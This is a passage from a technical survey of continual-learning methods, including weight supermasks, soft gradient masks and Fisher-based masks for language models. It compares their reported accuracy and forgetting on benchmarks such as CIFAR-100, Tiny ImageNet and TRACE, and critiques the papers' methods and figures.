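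In the extended 2023 paper, Kang and colleagues divided Tiny ImageNet into 40 tasks of five classes. With c = 10%, WSN reached 71.96% accuracy, compared with 59.60% for SupSup, 55.46% for PackNet and 77.10% for joint training. With c = 70%, WSN's accuracy fell to 67.18%, probably because the first task alone then freezes 70% of the weights. With c = 10%, the 40 masks together used only about 21% of the network, so most tasks must have relied heavily on weights trained on other tasks. When Kang and colleagues removed the reused weights from a task's mask, accuracy dropped severely.

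Yadav and Bansal's method, ExSSNeT, first finds a supermask over the current weights without changing them. It then trains only the selected weights that no earlier mask contains, and uses the other selected weights unchanged. If a new mask selects 100 weights and earlier masks include 20 of them, ExSSNeT trains the other 80. Once earlier masks cover every weight, it works exactly like SupSup.

They tested it with five tasks from CIFAR-100, five from Tiny ImageNet, and five from GLUE, a collection of language tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another. All methods received the task label, and the table shows average accuracy in per cent:

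| | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 75.5 | 53.7 | 87.7 |
| SupSup | 62.1 | 50.6 | 78.3 |
| Training all selected weights | 23.9 | 49.6 | 78.4 |
| ExSSNeT | 67.3 | 52.0 | 80.5 |

The freezing is necessary because training every selected weight, including those that earlier masks share, lost 54.4 points on old CIFAR-100 tasks (third row). On ImageNet, split into ten tasks of 100 classes each, ExSSNeT reached 74.77% accuracy, compared with 68.07% for SupSup.

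The GLUE result is limited evidence about language models because the masks cover only a small convolutional classifier. That classifier reads the output of BERT, a frozen pretrained language model that holds most of the knowledge of language. On another set of text tasks, ExSSNeT beat SupSup by only 0.8 points with BERT, but by 8.5 points when simpler word vectors replaced it. Training the selected weights thus helps most when the inputs to the masked network are poor. On GLUE, ExSSNeT scored 80.5%, slightly above joint training at 79.9% but seven points below separate models.

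Training the weights also makes learning partly dependent on task order. WSN and ExSSNeT still preserve every old task's output exactly, but later tasks have fewer weights to train, and their masks depend on the weights that earlier tasks trained.

### Storage and sharing

A mask stores one bit for each 32-bit weight, so 32 masks take as much space as the network itself. The 2,500 masks for scrambled digits would take as much space as 78 networks, but a separate network for each task would take 32 times as much space as the masks. Sparse masks compress well, and Kang and colleagues shrink WSN's masks by about 78% with Huffman coding, which gives frequent patterns shorter codes. On their benchmark of 100 tasks, the compressed masks still take 69% of the network's size, while the weights in use take about 11% at WSN's most accurate setting.

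Their comparison with SupSup overstates the difference in storage. For a benchmark with 20 tasks, they list SupSup's storage as 162.5% of the size of a network, which equals all the 32-bit weights plus 20 uncompressed one-bit masks (20/32 = 62.5%). But SupSup can recreate the weights from a seed, and its masks could be compressed too.

Wortsman and colleagues tried to stop storage from growing by recording all masks in a Hopfield network, a fixed-size memory that recovers stored patterns by descending an energy function. This method reached 97.43% accuracy on five digit-classification tasks. The memory's size grows with the square of the mask's length, so they had to mask units instead of weights. They did not report results on larger problems.

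Masks learned separately also overlap little more than they would by chance. If five masks each used a random tenth of the weights, an average of about 18% of a mask's weights would already be in earlier masks. Yadav and Bansal measured 17.3% for ExSSNeT on CIFAR-100 and 18.5% on Tiny ImageNet. For 100 tasks, the overlap expected by chance is 90%, and they measured 90.0%. By then few unused weights remain, and ExSSNeT's lead over SupSup on those tasks was only 0.9 points.

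Starting each new mask from a well-chosen earlier one increases the sharing. Before each new task, Yadav and Bansal test which earlier subnetwork's features best separate a small sample of the new data, and they start from that subnetwork's mask. Overlap rose to about 50%, and ExSSNeT's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 67.3% to 70.5%. SupSup gained more, from 62.1% to 67.1%, so on this benchmark a good starting mask improved accuracy about as much as training the weights did. Wortsman and colleagues had found a smaller gain, from 89.57% to 91.66% on 20 CIFAR-100 tasks, by starting each mask from the average of all earlier ones. *ImpressLearn* (2022) builds solutions to new tasks by combining a fixed set of earlier masks, which reduces the storage that each added task needs.

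## Soft masks: slowing changes to important parameters instead of blocking them

SupSup never runs out of weights, but each new task gains little from the earlier ones. HAT and PackNet let a new task use old weights, but each task leaves fewer weights for the next one to train. *Parameter-Level Soft-Masking for Continual Learning* (Konishi, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2023) attributes both problems to giving each task its own subnetwork. Once a task's subnetwork is frozen, later training cannot improve that task, and later tasks cannot adapt those weights.

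An earlier method, CAT, tried to fix this by comparing tasks. If a new task resembles an old one, CAT lifts the old task's mask so that training can update the weights it protected. Konishi and colleagues consider this risky, because mistaking a different task for a similar one causes forgetting, and the opposite mistake prevents transfer. Their method, SPG, leaves every weight trainable but slows changes to each one according to its importance to earlier tasks, so it doesn't need to decide which tasks are similar.

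### How SPG scores a weight and shrinks its updates

After training on a task, SPG runs the task's data through the network once more and computes the gradient g of the loss for every parameter, without changing any of them. It then standardizes the gradients within each layer and squashes them into the range from 0 to 1:

γ = |tanh((g − mean) / standard deviation)|.

A gradient equal to the layer's mean gives an importance of 0. A gradient one standard deviation from the mean gives 0.76, and one two standard deviations from it gives 0.96. Standardizing gradients within each layer prevents layers with large gradients from receiving all the protection.

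A parameter's importance score can go out of date when later training changes other weights. The old data are gone, so SPG passes the new task's images to each old task's output head, the layer that produces that task's answers. It then takes the gradient of the sum of that head's outputs instead of the gradient of a loss. This needs no labels and gives high scores to weights that strongly affect the old head. For each parameter, SPG keeps the largest value among the scores from all these heads and the score stored from earlier tasks, so it stores only one number per parameter, however many tasks there are.

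During the next task, each gradient becomes

g′ = (1 − γ) · g.

Suppose plain training would move a certain weight by 0.010 in one step. During task 1 its importance is 0, so it moves by the full 0.010. After task 1 its standardized gradient is 0.7, which gives an importance of 0.60, and the same step during task 2 shrinks to 0.004. After task 2, the weight scores 0.29 using the new head, but it now scores 0.80 using task 1's head. Its importance rises to 0.80, and the step during task 3 shrinks to 0.002. Without the scores from old heads, the importance would have stayed at 0.60 and the step at 0.004.

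SPG also slows learning in the new task's output head by multiplying the head's gradients by one minus the average importance of all the other parameters. Otherwise the head would learn much faster than the layers below it and do most of the adapting. SPG doesn't use a forward mask, so every task uses the whole network, and the task identity only selects the output head.

Unlike EWC's penalty, a soft mask never pulls a weight back towards its old value. In the earlier example of a weight with an old value of 0 and a new optimum of 1, the penalty stopped the weight at 0.09. With a soft mask and an importance of 0.9, the weight would still approach 1, but take about ten times as many steps. The protection therefore depends on other weights reducing the new task's error first. For example, if the output is the sum of two weights with importances of 0.8 and 0, the protected weight makes one sixth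 of the total change, and both weights stop moving once the error is gone.

Comparing forgetting after a fixed number of steps can also mislead, because a method that learns slowly forgets little in that time. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) therefore compares methods at the point where each has made the same progress on the new task. In this comparison, a gradient mask over the hidden units most important to the first task still reduced forgetting. Konishi and colleagues largely avoided this problem by training each task to convergence and reporting new learning separately from forgetting.

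The score has a weak theoretical basis. At a minimum of the loss, the gradient over the whole dataset is zero, so standardizing it magnifies the small gradients that remain. Konishi and colleagues argue that these gradients identify the weights that would take the network out of the minimum if changed, but near a minimum, the increase in loss from changing a weight depends mostly on curvature. Their pruning test is better evidence that the score identifies important weights. Accuracy on the first of ten CIFAR-100 tasks was 75.5% before pruning. It fell to 73.6% when the lowest-scoring 10% of weights were removed, 69.5% when a random 10% were removed, and 19.4% when the highest-scoring 10% were removed.

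### Results on dissimilar and similar tasks

Konishi and colleagues used a small version of AlexNet with five layers below the output heads. For dissimilar tasks, they divided CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet into 10 or 20 tasks with different classes, and ImageNet into 100 tasks. They also used two sets of similar tasks, in which only the person changed from one task to the next. In one set the network judged whether a celebrity was smiling, and in the other it recognized symbols written by one person.

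The table shows averages over the benchmarks of each kind. FWT is the accuracy just after learning a task minus that of a separate network, in points:

| | Dissimilar: accuracy (%) | BWT | FWT | Similar: accuracy (%) | BWT | FWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPG | 61.8 | −4.0 | 7.5 | 87.4 | 1.8 | 7.3 |
| WSN | 60.7 | 0 | 2.7 | 84.9 | 0 | 6.4 |
| SupSup | 57.7 | 0 | −0.4 | 78.3 | 0 | −0.2 |
| HAT | 55.4 | 0 | −2.7 | 82.3 | 0 | 3.8 |
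| Synaptic intelligence | 55.2 | −11.8 | 9.1 | 87.2 | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| EWC | 45.1 | −10.9 | −2.5 | 85.2 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 42.8 | −12.3 | −3.6 | 85.3 | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| Separate networks | 58.1 | – | – | 78.5 | – | – |
| Joint training | 66.4 | – | – | 87.3 | – | – |

On dissimilar tasks, SPG lost an average of four points to forgetting, but it learned new tasks so much better than HAT and SupSup that its final accuracy was still higher than theirs. Its lead over WSN comes entirely from the 100 ImageNet tasks, where SPG reached 58.1% and WSN 51.9%. On the other four benchmarks, the two were about level.

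On similar tasks, even plain fine-tuning beat HAT by three points, because there was little forgetting to prevent and freezing weights only held back learning. SPG matched joint training, but synaptic intelligence came within 0.2 points of it, so these benchmarks are stronger evidence that hard masks hurt performance on similar tasks than that soft masks have a special advantage.

SPG changes both the score and the way it protects weights, and Konishi and colleagues tested the two changes separately. These are the average accuracies on dissimilar tasks, in per cent:

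| | Fisher information | SPG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 45.1 | 54.6 |
| Soft mask | 54.4 | 61.8 |

Each change makes a difference of seven to ten points. Turning SPG's scores into a hard gradient mask, using the best of four thresholds for each benchmark, lowered the average from 61.8% to 57.7%. This is the most direct comparison of soft and hard masks, although the hard version had no forward mask and so could not guarantee that old outputs would stay the same. The scores from old heads added 2.7 points, and slowing changes to the new head added 1.8.

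Soft masks also use up capacity more slowly, though the published figures exaggerate the difference. After the 100 ImageNet tasks, HAT had completely blocked 99.9% of the weights and SPG 6.3%, but SPG's figure leaves out weights that are almost blocked, such as one with an importance of 0.99, which receives only 1% of its gradient. Importance also never falls, because SPG keeps each weight's highest score across tasks. If each task gave a random tenth of the weights a score above 0.9, about 65% of the weights would have one after ten tasks. Rising importance did not stop SPG from learning in these experiments, and its forward transfer tended to grow as tasks accumulated.

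### When soft masks do worse than hard ones

Chen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Redundancy-Free Sub-networks in Continual Learning*, ran SPG again and found it far behind the hard masks. They were testing a hard-mask method of their own, which beat all the others. The table compares final accuracy on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, in per cent:

| | AlexNet, Konishi and colleagues | AlexNet, Chen and colleagues | ResNet-18, Chen and colleagues |
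|---|---|---|---|
| SPG | 67.7 | 69.1 | 48.0 |
| SupSup | 66.2 | 67.3 | 79.9 |
| WSN | 69.3 | 82.3 | 86.5 |
| EWC | 61.6 | 75.3 | 74.1 |
| Separate networks | 66.9 | 79.1 | 85.2 |

On AlexNet, SPG's accuracy and BWT hardly changed, with BWT at −5.5 points compared with −5.3. But the accuracy of separate networks rose by 12 points and that of WSN by 13. The two groups may have used different versions of AlexNet, and Chen and colleagues trained for 300 passes per task. Compared with these stronger baselines, SPG no longer gained anything from earlier tasks.

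On ResNet-18, SPG lost 17.7 points of accuracy to forgetting, and its accuracy on newly learned tasks was 21.2 points lower than that of separate networks. On Tiny ImageNet split into 20 tasks, it reached 17.0%, barely above fine-tuning at 16.3% and far below WSN at 61.0%. Most of that shortfall came from poor learning, which soft masks were meant to improve.

The cause is unclear. The Adam optimizer may have undone some of the slowing, as it probably did in AdaHAT, but Chen and colleagues also used Adam on AlexNet, where SPG did well. Unprotected batch normalization in ResNet-18 could explain some of the forgetting but not the poor learning. SPG has no settings of its own to adjust for a new architecture, so its good results on AlexNet may not carry over to other networks.

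### How much isolation prevents transfer

The strongest objection to hard isolation is that it rules out backward transfer. But the possible gain was small even on the similar tasks, where SPG's backward transfer was only 1.8 points.

WSN, which reuses frozen weights, comes close to SPG in forward transfer. It learned similar tasks 6.4 points better than separate networks did, compared with 7.3 points for SPG. SupSup lacks transfer because it learns each mask independently, and *Sub-network Discovery and Soft-masking for Continual Learning of Mixed Tasks* (2023) changes only that part. It keeps the fixed random network and a binary mask for each task, but starts each new task from mask scores that contain knowledge from earlier tasks. Soft masks then protect this knowledge while the scores adapt to the new task.

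ETCL, a method by Wang and colleagues, also combines hard masks with transfer. When a new task resembles an old one, ETCL first aligns the new task's gradient with that of the old task's subnetwork, so that training starts in a direction that suits both. To improve old tasks, it updates only their weights in the classification layer, in directions that should not cause forgetting, and keeps the features below frozen.

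They derive an upper bound on the error when one task uses what another has learned. The bound is the sum of the error on the other task, the distance between the two sets of data and the disagreement between their correct answers. They conclude that only very similar tasks can help one another, which seems to conflict with SPG's forward transfer of 7.5 points on dissimilar tasks. But Konishi and colleagues called tasks dissimilar if their classes differed, and all the classes came from the same collection of photographs, so features such as edges and textures could help with all of them. The bound also doesn't prove that transfer must be harmful, because the error can be small even when its upper bound is large.

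### DAS: soft masks for a language model

A pretrained language model already has knowledge worth keeping, spread through the whole network, before it learns its first new task. Ke, Shao and colleagues adapted soft masks to this case in a method called DAS (*Continual Pre-training of Language Models*, 2023). They continued training RoBERTa on unlabelled text from six domains in turn, including restaurant reviews and medical papers. After the last domain, they fine-tuned the model on a classification task from each domain to see how useful the training had been.

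DAS scores attention heads and neurons instead of single weights. An attention head is a component of the network that decides which other words to draw on when processing a word. DAS imagines a multiplier of 1 on each unit's output and measures how strongly the loss reacts to it:

I = average over inputs of |∂L / ∂multiplier|.

The multiplier stays fixed because only its gradient is needed. Like SPG, DAS standardizes the scores within each layer, squashes them, and keeps the maximum over domains.

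For a domain it has just learned, DAS uses the ordinary training loss, which measures how well the model predicts hidden words. It can't do this for RoBERTa's general knowledge because the original training data are unavailable. Instead, it passes the same domain text through the model twice with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, so the two output distributions differ slightly. DAS uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a measure of how far apart they are, as the loss L. The model's robustness to this noise depends on the units with large gradients, so DAS treats these units as important to general knowledge and protects them.

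DAS builds on the method that *Adapting a Language Model While Preserving its General Knowledge* (Ke, Shao and colleagues, 2023) used for a single domain, which put soft masks on attention heads. DAS also adds a contrastive term to the training loss that pushes the model's full output away from a version in which each unit's output is multiplied by its importance. The weighted version represents what the model already knew, so the term encourages the model to learn something new from each domain.

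The table shows the average score on the six classification tasks, over five runs, and the BWT of those scores:

| | Average score (%) | BWT (points) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa without domain training | 79.27 | – |
| A separate model for each domain | 80.89 | – |
| One model trained on all domains together | 81.50 | – |
| Domains in turn, no protection | 80.77 | −1.05 |
| EWC | 79.68 | 0.01 |
| HAT | 75.65 | 0.29 |
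| DAS without the contrastive term | 80.89 | 0.23 |
| DAS without soft masks | 81.48 | 0.12 |
| DAS | 81.91 | 0.60 |

HAT showed no forgetting, but it scored below the original RoBERTa. Its forward mask gives each classification task only one domain's subnetwork, which cuts off general knowledge stored elsewhere in the model. This is a good argument against forward masks in a pretrained model, but it doesn't apply to gradient masks, which leave the whole model available.

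The soft masks contributed less to DAS's score than the contrastive term did. Without that term, DAS scored only 0.12 points above unprotected training, although the masks turned a loss of about one point on earlier domains into a slight gain. With the term, adding the masks raised the score by 0.43 points. *FGGM* (2026) cites a comparison in which DAS showed less plasticity than MIGU, a method that chooses its gradient mask based on the new task.

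Ke and colleagues got nearly the same result, 81.81%, when they computed the robustness score on Wikipedia text instead of domain text. Scoring units by word prediction on Wikipedia gave 80.88%. The importance scores of attention heads computed on text from different domains were also similar, with cosine similarities of about 0.9, so the scores depend more on the model than on the text sample. But all six classification tasks came from the training domains, so the results don't directly show how much general knowledge the masks preserved.

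### SPARS: freezing the top weights and restraining their neighbours

Aldaajani, Hakami and Thafar (2026), in *SPARS*, combine a hard mask with a penalty. After each task, SPARS ranks all weights by their empirical Fisher information or by a new confidence score, the average squared gradient of the largest class score. The confidence score needs no labels. SPARS then treats the weights in three ways:

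- It freezes the k weights with the highest scores, along with all those it froze after earlier tasks.
- It penalizes changes to weights next to a frozen one in the same convolutional kernel, the small grid of weights that a filter slides across an image.
- It trains all other weights freely.

All tasks share the frozen weights, and no mask switches weights off in the forward pass. A kernel is usually 3×3, so a frozen weight in the centre has eight neighbours and one in a corner has three. The idea is that neighbouring weights act together on the same patch of the image, so changing even a low-scoring weight can spoil the effect of another.

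With ResNet-18 and task labels, SPARS reached 89.35% on five CIFAR-10 tasks and 61.61% on ten Tiny ImageNet tasks using the empirical Fisher. The confidence score worked about as well, giving 89.70% and 60.29%. The paper compares the Tiny ImageNet result with 49.36% for WSN, 21.14% for SPG and 19.20% for EWC. This comparison is unsound because those three figures are accuracies after the last task, while SPARS's figure is the average of the accuracies after each task. The WSN and SPG figures come from Chen and colleagues, and the EWC figure matches one from Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*. The two measures can differ substantially, as in the invented three-task table near the start, where final accuracy is 74.7% but the average over the three stages is 81.2%.

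The training conditions also differed. On Tiny ImageNet, separate networks reached only 49.98% in Chen and colleagues' tests, while joint training reached 82.04% in Buzzega and colleagues' tests. A gap that large makes it impossible to tell how much of SPARS's lead comes from the method.

The paper's ablations suggest that the neighbours matter little. On Tiny ImageNet without task labels, raising the penalty's strength from 0 to 1,000 reduced forgetting somewhat but hardly changed accuracy. At the standard setting, the penalty's gradient was about 0.0014% of the size of the main loss gradient. More than 80% of the frozen weights were neighbours of other frozen weights, so the penalty often had few weights left to act on.

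The penalty may also contain an error. The printed algorithm adds λF(θ_old − θ_new)² directly to the gradient, but the derivative of a quadratic penalty is proportional to the difference itself, with a sign that moves the weight back towards its old value. The squared difference is never negative, so it pushes the weight in the same direction whether the weight has risen or fallen. It is also much smaller than the difference itself when the change is small. If the code follows the printed formula, this would help explain why the penalty has so little effect.

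The number of frozen weights made little difference either. Increasing k for later tasks from 100,000 to 700,000 changed average accuracy by at most 0.12 points, and forgetting stayed between 14.6 and 15.9 points. All these runs froze 900,000 weights after the first task, so they don't show what would happen without freezing. The learning rate may also explain the stability. It was 0.9 for the output layer but only 0.00001 for the main network, which slows changes to all of the main network's weights, including the unimportant ones.

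When task labels are unavailable, SPARS replaces the output layer at test time with quadratic discriminant analysis, which describes each class by the mean and covariance of its features. It reached 59.28% on CIFAR-10 and 36.13% on Tiny ImageNet. Using one covariance matrix for all classes lowered the CIFAR-10 score by 17.75 points, so the choice of classifier affected the result far more than the masks did in any of the ablations. ResNet-18 produces 512 features, so each class's covariance matrix has about 131,000 distinct entries. Storing these matrices for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet takes about 26 million numbers, more than twice the number of weights in the network.

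## Gradient masks chosen from the new task: MIGU and FGGM

Most people who fine-tune a large language model can download its weights but not its training data, as was the case for DAS with RoBERTa. Without that data, they can't compute Fisher scores for the model's existing abilities or do the retraining that PackNet requires. Du, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Continual Learning Abilities in Language Models*, point out that accurate task labels are often missing as well. A chatbot, for example, receives requests of every kind without the labels that PackNet and HAT need.

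The size of language models adds to the difficulty. For a model with seven billion weights, EWC's scores and old weight values would take 56 GB at 32 bits per number, and a weight mask would take 875 MB per task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write in *TRACE* that one language model has to serve many tasks, and that it is hard to answer queries for several tasks at once if each needs its own version of the network.

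MIGU and FGGM avoid these problems by scoring parameters on the new task, for which data are available. They train the parameters with the highest scores and freeze the rest. Both need only a gradient mask, which can be deleted after training.

### What a new-task mask can protect

EWC uses scores from old tasks to decide what to protect, whereas these methods use scores from the new task to decide what to train. Suppose a model has four weights with the following importance scores, and the mask trains the top two for the new task:

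| Weight | Score on the new task | Score on old abilities (unknown) | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | Trained |
| B | 6 | 1 | Trained |
| C | 2 | 7 | Frozen |
| D | 1 | 1 | Frozen |

The mask protects C but lets A change, even though the old abilities depend most on A. A mask chosen from the new task therefore can't guarantee that old abilities survive. It may still reduce forgetting, either because fewer weights change or because different tasks train different weights. If the first effect is the main one, a random mask of the same size should work about as well.

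New-task scores may also happen to protect the right weights. *A Deafening Silence* found that forgetting concentrates in the output embeddings of tokens that rarely occur in the new data. These embeddings usually receive small gradients, so a gradient-based score would tend to freeze them. Without a mask, Adam can turn even small gradients into sizeable updates. MIGU can't protect these embeddings because it masks only the attention and feed-forward layers.

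### MIGU: masking by output magnitude

A linear layer turns an input x into outputs hᵢ = x · wᵢ, where wᵢ contains all the weights leading to output i. MIGU takes the absolute values of these outputs, scales them to sum to one, and averages them over all tokens in the batch. With the threshold at 0.7, it updates the weights leading to the 30% of outputs with the largest averages and sets the other gradients to zero.

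The model computes these outputs anyway, so MIGU needs no separate scoring pass. In Du and colleagues' tests, MIGU lengthened training by about 10%, while DAS took 2.5 to 3 times as long as plain training. MIGU makes a new mask for every batch, so a weight frozen in one batch may change in the next. Over a whole task, MIGU can change far more than 30% of the weights.

Du and colleagues chose this score because they had noticed that different tasks produce different patterns of large and small outputs. They trained T5-large, an encoder–decoder language model, on sequences of four and fifteen text tasks. The table shows final average accuracy in per cent:

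| | Four tasks | Fifteen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75.7 | 68.3 |
| Full fine-tuning with MIGU | 78.8 | 73.8 |
| LoRA | 67.9 | 46.0 |
| LoRA with MIGU | 73.3 | 61.2 |
| LoRA with replay | 74.5 | 75.2 |
| LoRA with replay and MIGU | 76.2 | 76.5 |

The learning rate mattered much more than the mask. On the four tasks, full fine-tuning without MIGU reached 22.2% at a learning rate of 0.001, 45.3% at 0.0003, 75.7% at 0.0001 and 76.1% at 0.00003. Earlier work had reported 28.5% for the same baseline, which almost any method would have beaten. LoRA showed the largest gain from MIGU, but Du and colleagues published no learning-rate search for LoRA, so some of that gain may come simply from smaller updates.

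The choice of score for selecting weights made less difference. In a separate comparison, full fine-tuning reached 76.5% on the four tasks and 69.6% on the fifteen. Selecting weights by output magnitude gave 78.8% and 74.7%, by gradient 78.4% and 72.3%, and by weight size 77.2% and 71.3%. All three masks did better than full fine-tuning, but the comparison did not include a random mask.

MIGU also added little to O-LoRA, which trains a new adapter for each task and keeps the adapters in orthogonal directions. On the four tasks, Du and colleagues' results for the three task orders average 76.6% both with and without MIGU. Their summary shows a gain of 0.8 points, from 75.8% to 76.6%, which appears to be an error.

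On the six text domains used to test DAS, MIGU raised average accuracy from 80.77% to 81.19%, while DAS reached 81.07%. DAS did slightly better than MIGU on the first two domains (80.30% against 80.14%) but worse on the last two (81.16% against 82.41%). Du and colleagues also used LoRA to train Llama-2-7B on programming questions. After 32 passes, the model trained with MIGU scored 59.4% on three tests of commonsense and science, against 58.4% without MIGU, and had learned about as much programming.

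### FGGM: masking by Fisher information

*FGGM*, which Alibaba's Tongyi Lab published in January 2026, replaces output magnitudes with the diagonal Fisher information. For each new task, it goes through four steps:

1. Compute the empirical Fisher score of each weight on the task's training data.
2. In each weight matrix, add up the scores of all weights leading into the same output neuron: Fᵣ = Σ Fᵣ,c, summed over the inputs c. Biases keep their individual scores.
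3. Set a threshold so that a chosen share of the scores lies above it. The mask is 1 above the threshold and 0 below.
4. Train on the task, multiplying every gradient by its mask value.

FGGM computes the scores before training, when the model still makes many errors, so they are less likely to vanish than scores taken from a converged model. The scores show which weights receive the largest gradients from the new task. Unlike MIGU, FGGM uses the same mask throughout a task.

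Summing the Fisher scores for each neuron in step 2 can change which weights FGGM trains. Suppose three neurons have two input weights each, with scores of (0.9, 0.1), (0.4, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.1). The sums are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.3. If the mask selects one neuron, FGGM trains both weights of the first, including the one that scored 0.1. Selecting the two highest-scoring weights individually would instead pick those that scored 0.9 and 0.5. The paper argues that sums are less noisy than individual scores and keep together the weights that jointly determine a neuron's output.

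FGGM's formula for the mask threshold contradicts the paper's explanation of it. The formula sets a mask entry to 1 if its score exceeds the (1 − α) quantile. With α = 0.7, that is the 0.3 quantile, so FGGM would train 70% of the parameters. But according to the text, α = 0.7 keeps only the top 30%, which makes α the share that FGGM freezes. The paper's results fit the text, because new-task performance falls as α rises. Implementations should therefore use the α quantile.

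### TRACE: eight tasks and six general tests

TRACE is a benchmark for continual learning in language models that have already learned to follow instructions. It has eight tasks, each with 5,000 training and 2,000 test examples:

- C-STANCE: judging the stance of Chinese social media posts.
- FOMC: deciding whether statements from the US Federal Reserve favour tighter or looser monetary policy.
- MeetingBank: summarizing city council meetings.
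- Py150: writing the next line of a Python program.
- ScienceQA: answering school science questions.
- NumGLUE-cm and NumGLUE-ds: solving two kinds of arithmetic problem.
- 20Minuten: simplifying German news articles.

TRACE's main score, overall performance, is the average over all eight tasks after the last one, so it corresponds to ACC. Its backward transfer score divides the summed changes by the number of tasks, T, instead of T − 1, so with eight tasks it is one eighth smaller than the standard BWT.

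Some TRACE scores depend on the format of an answer as well as its content. *SAE-FD* (2026), which uses the benchmark, explains that an answer to C-STANCE, FOMC or NumGLUE counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference text. A model can therefore gain points by learning the expected format.

To measure what happens to older abilities, Wang and colleagues test the model before and after the eight tasks on six general benchmarks and average the changes. These are their results for full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat:

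| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (factual knowledge) | 46.56 | 46.43 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 26.08 | 3.49 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 40.23 | 30.11 |
| TyDiQA (questions in several languages) | 23.47 | 33.23 |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 70.55 | 77.89 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.22 | 76.50 |

The average fell by only 2.58 points because gains on TyDiQA and BoolQ offset much of the collapse in mathematics. That collapse may not be entirely a loss of skill, since the NumGLUE answers are bare numbers and training on them may teach a model to skip the working that GSM8K problems require. The model's BBH score rose after training on ScienceQA, whose answers include explanations, but fell after other tasks.

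### FGGM's results on Qwen2

The main experiment trained Qwen2-1.5B on the eight TRACE tasks in turn. "General" is the average score on the same six benchmarks, and both masking methods used a threshold of 0.7:

| | General | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 52.45 | 31.19 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 50.89 | 49.22 |
| EWC | 50.81 | 49.69 |
| Replay | 53.66 | 51.64 |
| LoRA | 49.48 | 43.02 |
| MIGU | 55.21 | 44.08 |
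| FGGM | 55.75 | 46.00 |

FGGM scored 4.86 points higher than plain fine-tuning on the general benchmarks but 3.22 points lower on TRACE. Plain fine-tuning raised the TRACE score by 18 points, and FGGM achieved about four fifths of that gain. Replay did better than plain fine-tuning on both measures, though it needs stored examples. The paper doesn't report backward transfer, so it's unclear whether FGGM's lower TRACE score comes from learning the tasks less well or from forgetting them later.

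The general score reflects gains from training as well as forgetting. Plain fine-tuning lowered it by only 1.56 points, so preventing all of that loss would have brought it back to 52.45. FGGM scored 3.30 points higher than that, so training improved either some of the tested abilities or the way the model presented its answers. The paper reports only the average, so there could also be a collapse like the one in Llama's mathematics that the average doesn't show.

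The effect of α shows the trade-off more fully:

| Share frozen (α) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 53.81 | 53.92 | 55.75 | 56.21 | 57.65 |
| TRACE | 49.56 | 48.23 | 46.00 | 44.85 | 40.12 |

Freezing half the parameters gave higher scores than plain fine-tuning on both measures, but the TRACE advantage is only 0.34 points and the paper doesn't report variation between runs. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 added 3.84 points to the general score and lowered the TRACE score by 9.44. If α were 1, every parameter would be frozen and the general score would stay at its original 52.45. The general score must therefore fall by more than five points between 90% and 100% frozen, which is further evidence that some training helps on these benchmarks.

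FGGM also beat MIGU on both measures at α = 0.7 and at α = 0.8. This suggests that its mask is better than MIGU's, although the paper tested MIGU at only one threshold. The advantage may not come entirely from the Fisher scores, because FGGM also keeps its mask fixed during a task. Adding up the Fisher scores for each output neuron helped slightly. Without this step, the results were 54.85 on the general benchmarks and 45.72 on TRACE. Adding them up for each input instead lowered the results to 53.16 and 43.15.

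With Qwen2-7B, FGGM scored 70.83 on the general benchmarks and 60.77 on TRACE, compared with 68.92 and 58.66 for MIGU. FGGM's lead on the general benchmarks was larger than it was with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. But the paper gives no 7B results for the untouched model or plain fine-tuning, so these figures don't show how much forgetting either mask prevented.

A smaller test trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on programming questions. At all eight points measured during training, FGGM scored higher than plain fine-tuning and MIGU on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Its score ranged from 17.07% to 25.00%, or 28 to 41 problems solved. Its BBH score also stayed higher, so the model forgot less while learning more of the new task.

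### Training only 0.1% of the weights

*Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* (Wang, Zhang and Zheng, 2025) had already used new-task Fisher scores, with a much smaller mask. Its method, PIECE, trains the 0.1% of individual weights with the highest scores. A second version scores each weight by dividing the size of its average gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient. If four examples give a weight gradients of 3, −3, 3 and −3, its Fisher score is 9, but its second score is 0 because the gradients cancel. A weight with gradients of 1, 1, 1 and 1 scores 1 on both measures. The second version therefore favors weights whose gradients are consistent across examples.

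They trained Llama3-8B on the TRACE tasks, with 1,000 examples per task, and used HumanEval to test whether it could still program. These are the results for their first task order:

| | HumanEval (%) | TRACE | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.0 | 39.22 | −10.69 |
| MIGU at 0.1% | 0.0 | 37.65 | −10.02 |
| LoRA | 28.05 | 46.04 | −4.39 |
| PIECE, Fisher score | 29.88 | 50.05 | −2.66 |
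| PIECE, second score | 32.32 | 49.05 | −1.78 |

MIGU did as badly as plain fine-tuning, probably because its mask changes with every batch, which lets far more than 0.1% of the weights change over a task. A fixed mask restricts updates to the same weights until the next task. The HumanEval scores of zero may exaggerate the loss of programming ability, since the last task in this order trained the model to write a single line of code, while HumanEval requires complete functions.

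The advantage almost disappeared with Qwen3-14B, which was trained for one pass per task instead of five. Across three task orders, plain fine-tuning scored between 57.93% and 62.80% on HumanEval, and PIECE with the second score scored between 56.10% and 61.59%. PIECE with the Fisher score did worse than both, at 50.00% to 51.83%. Training for fewer passes may therefore protect an old ability about as well as a mask does.

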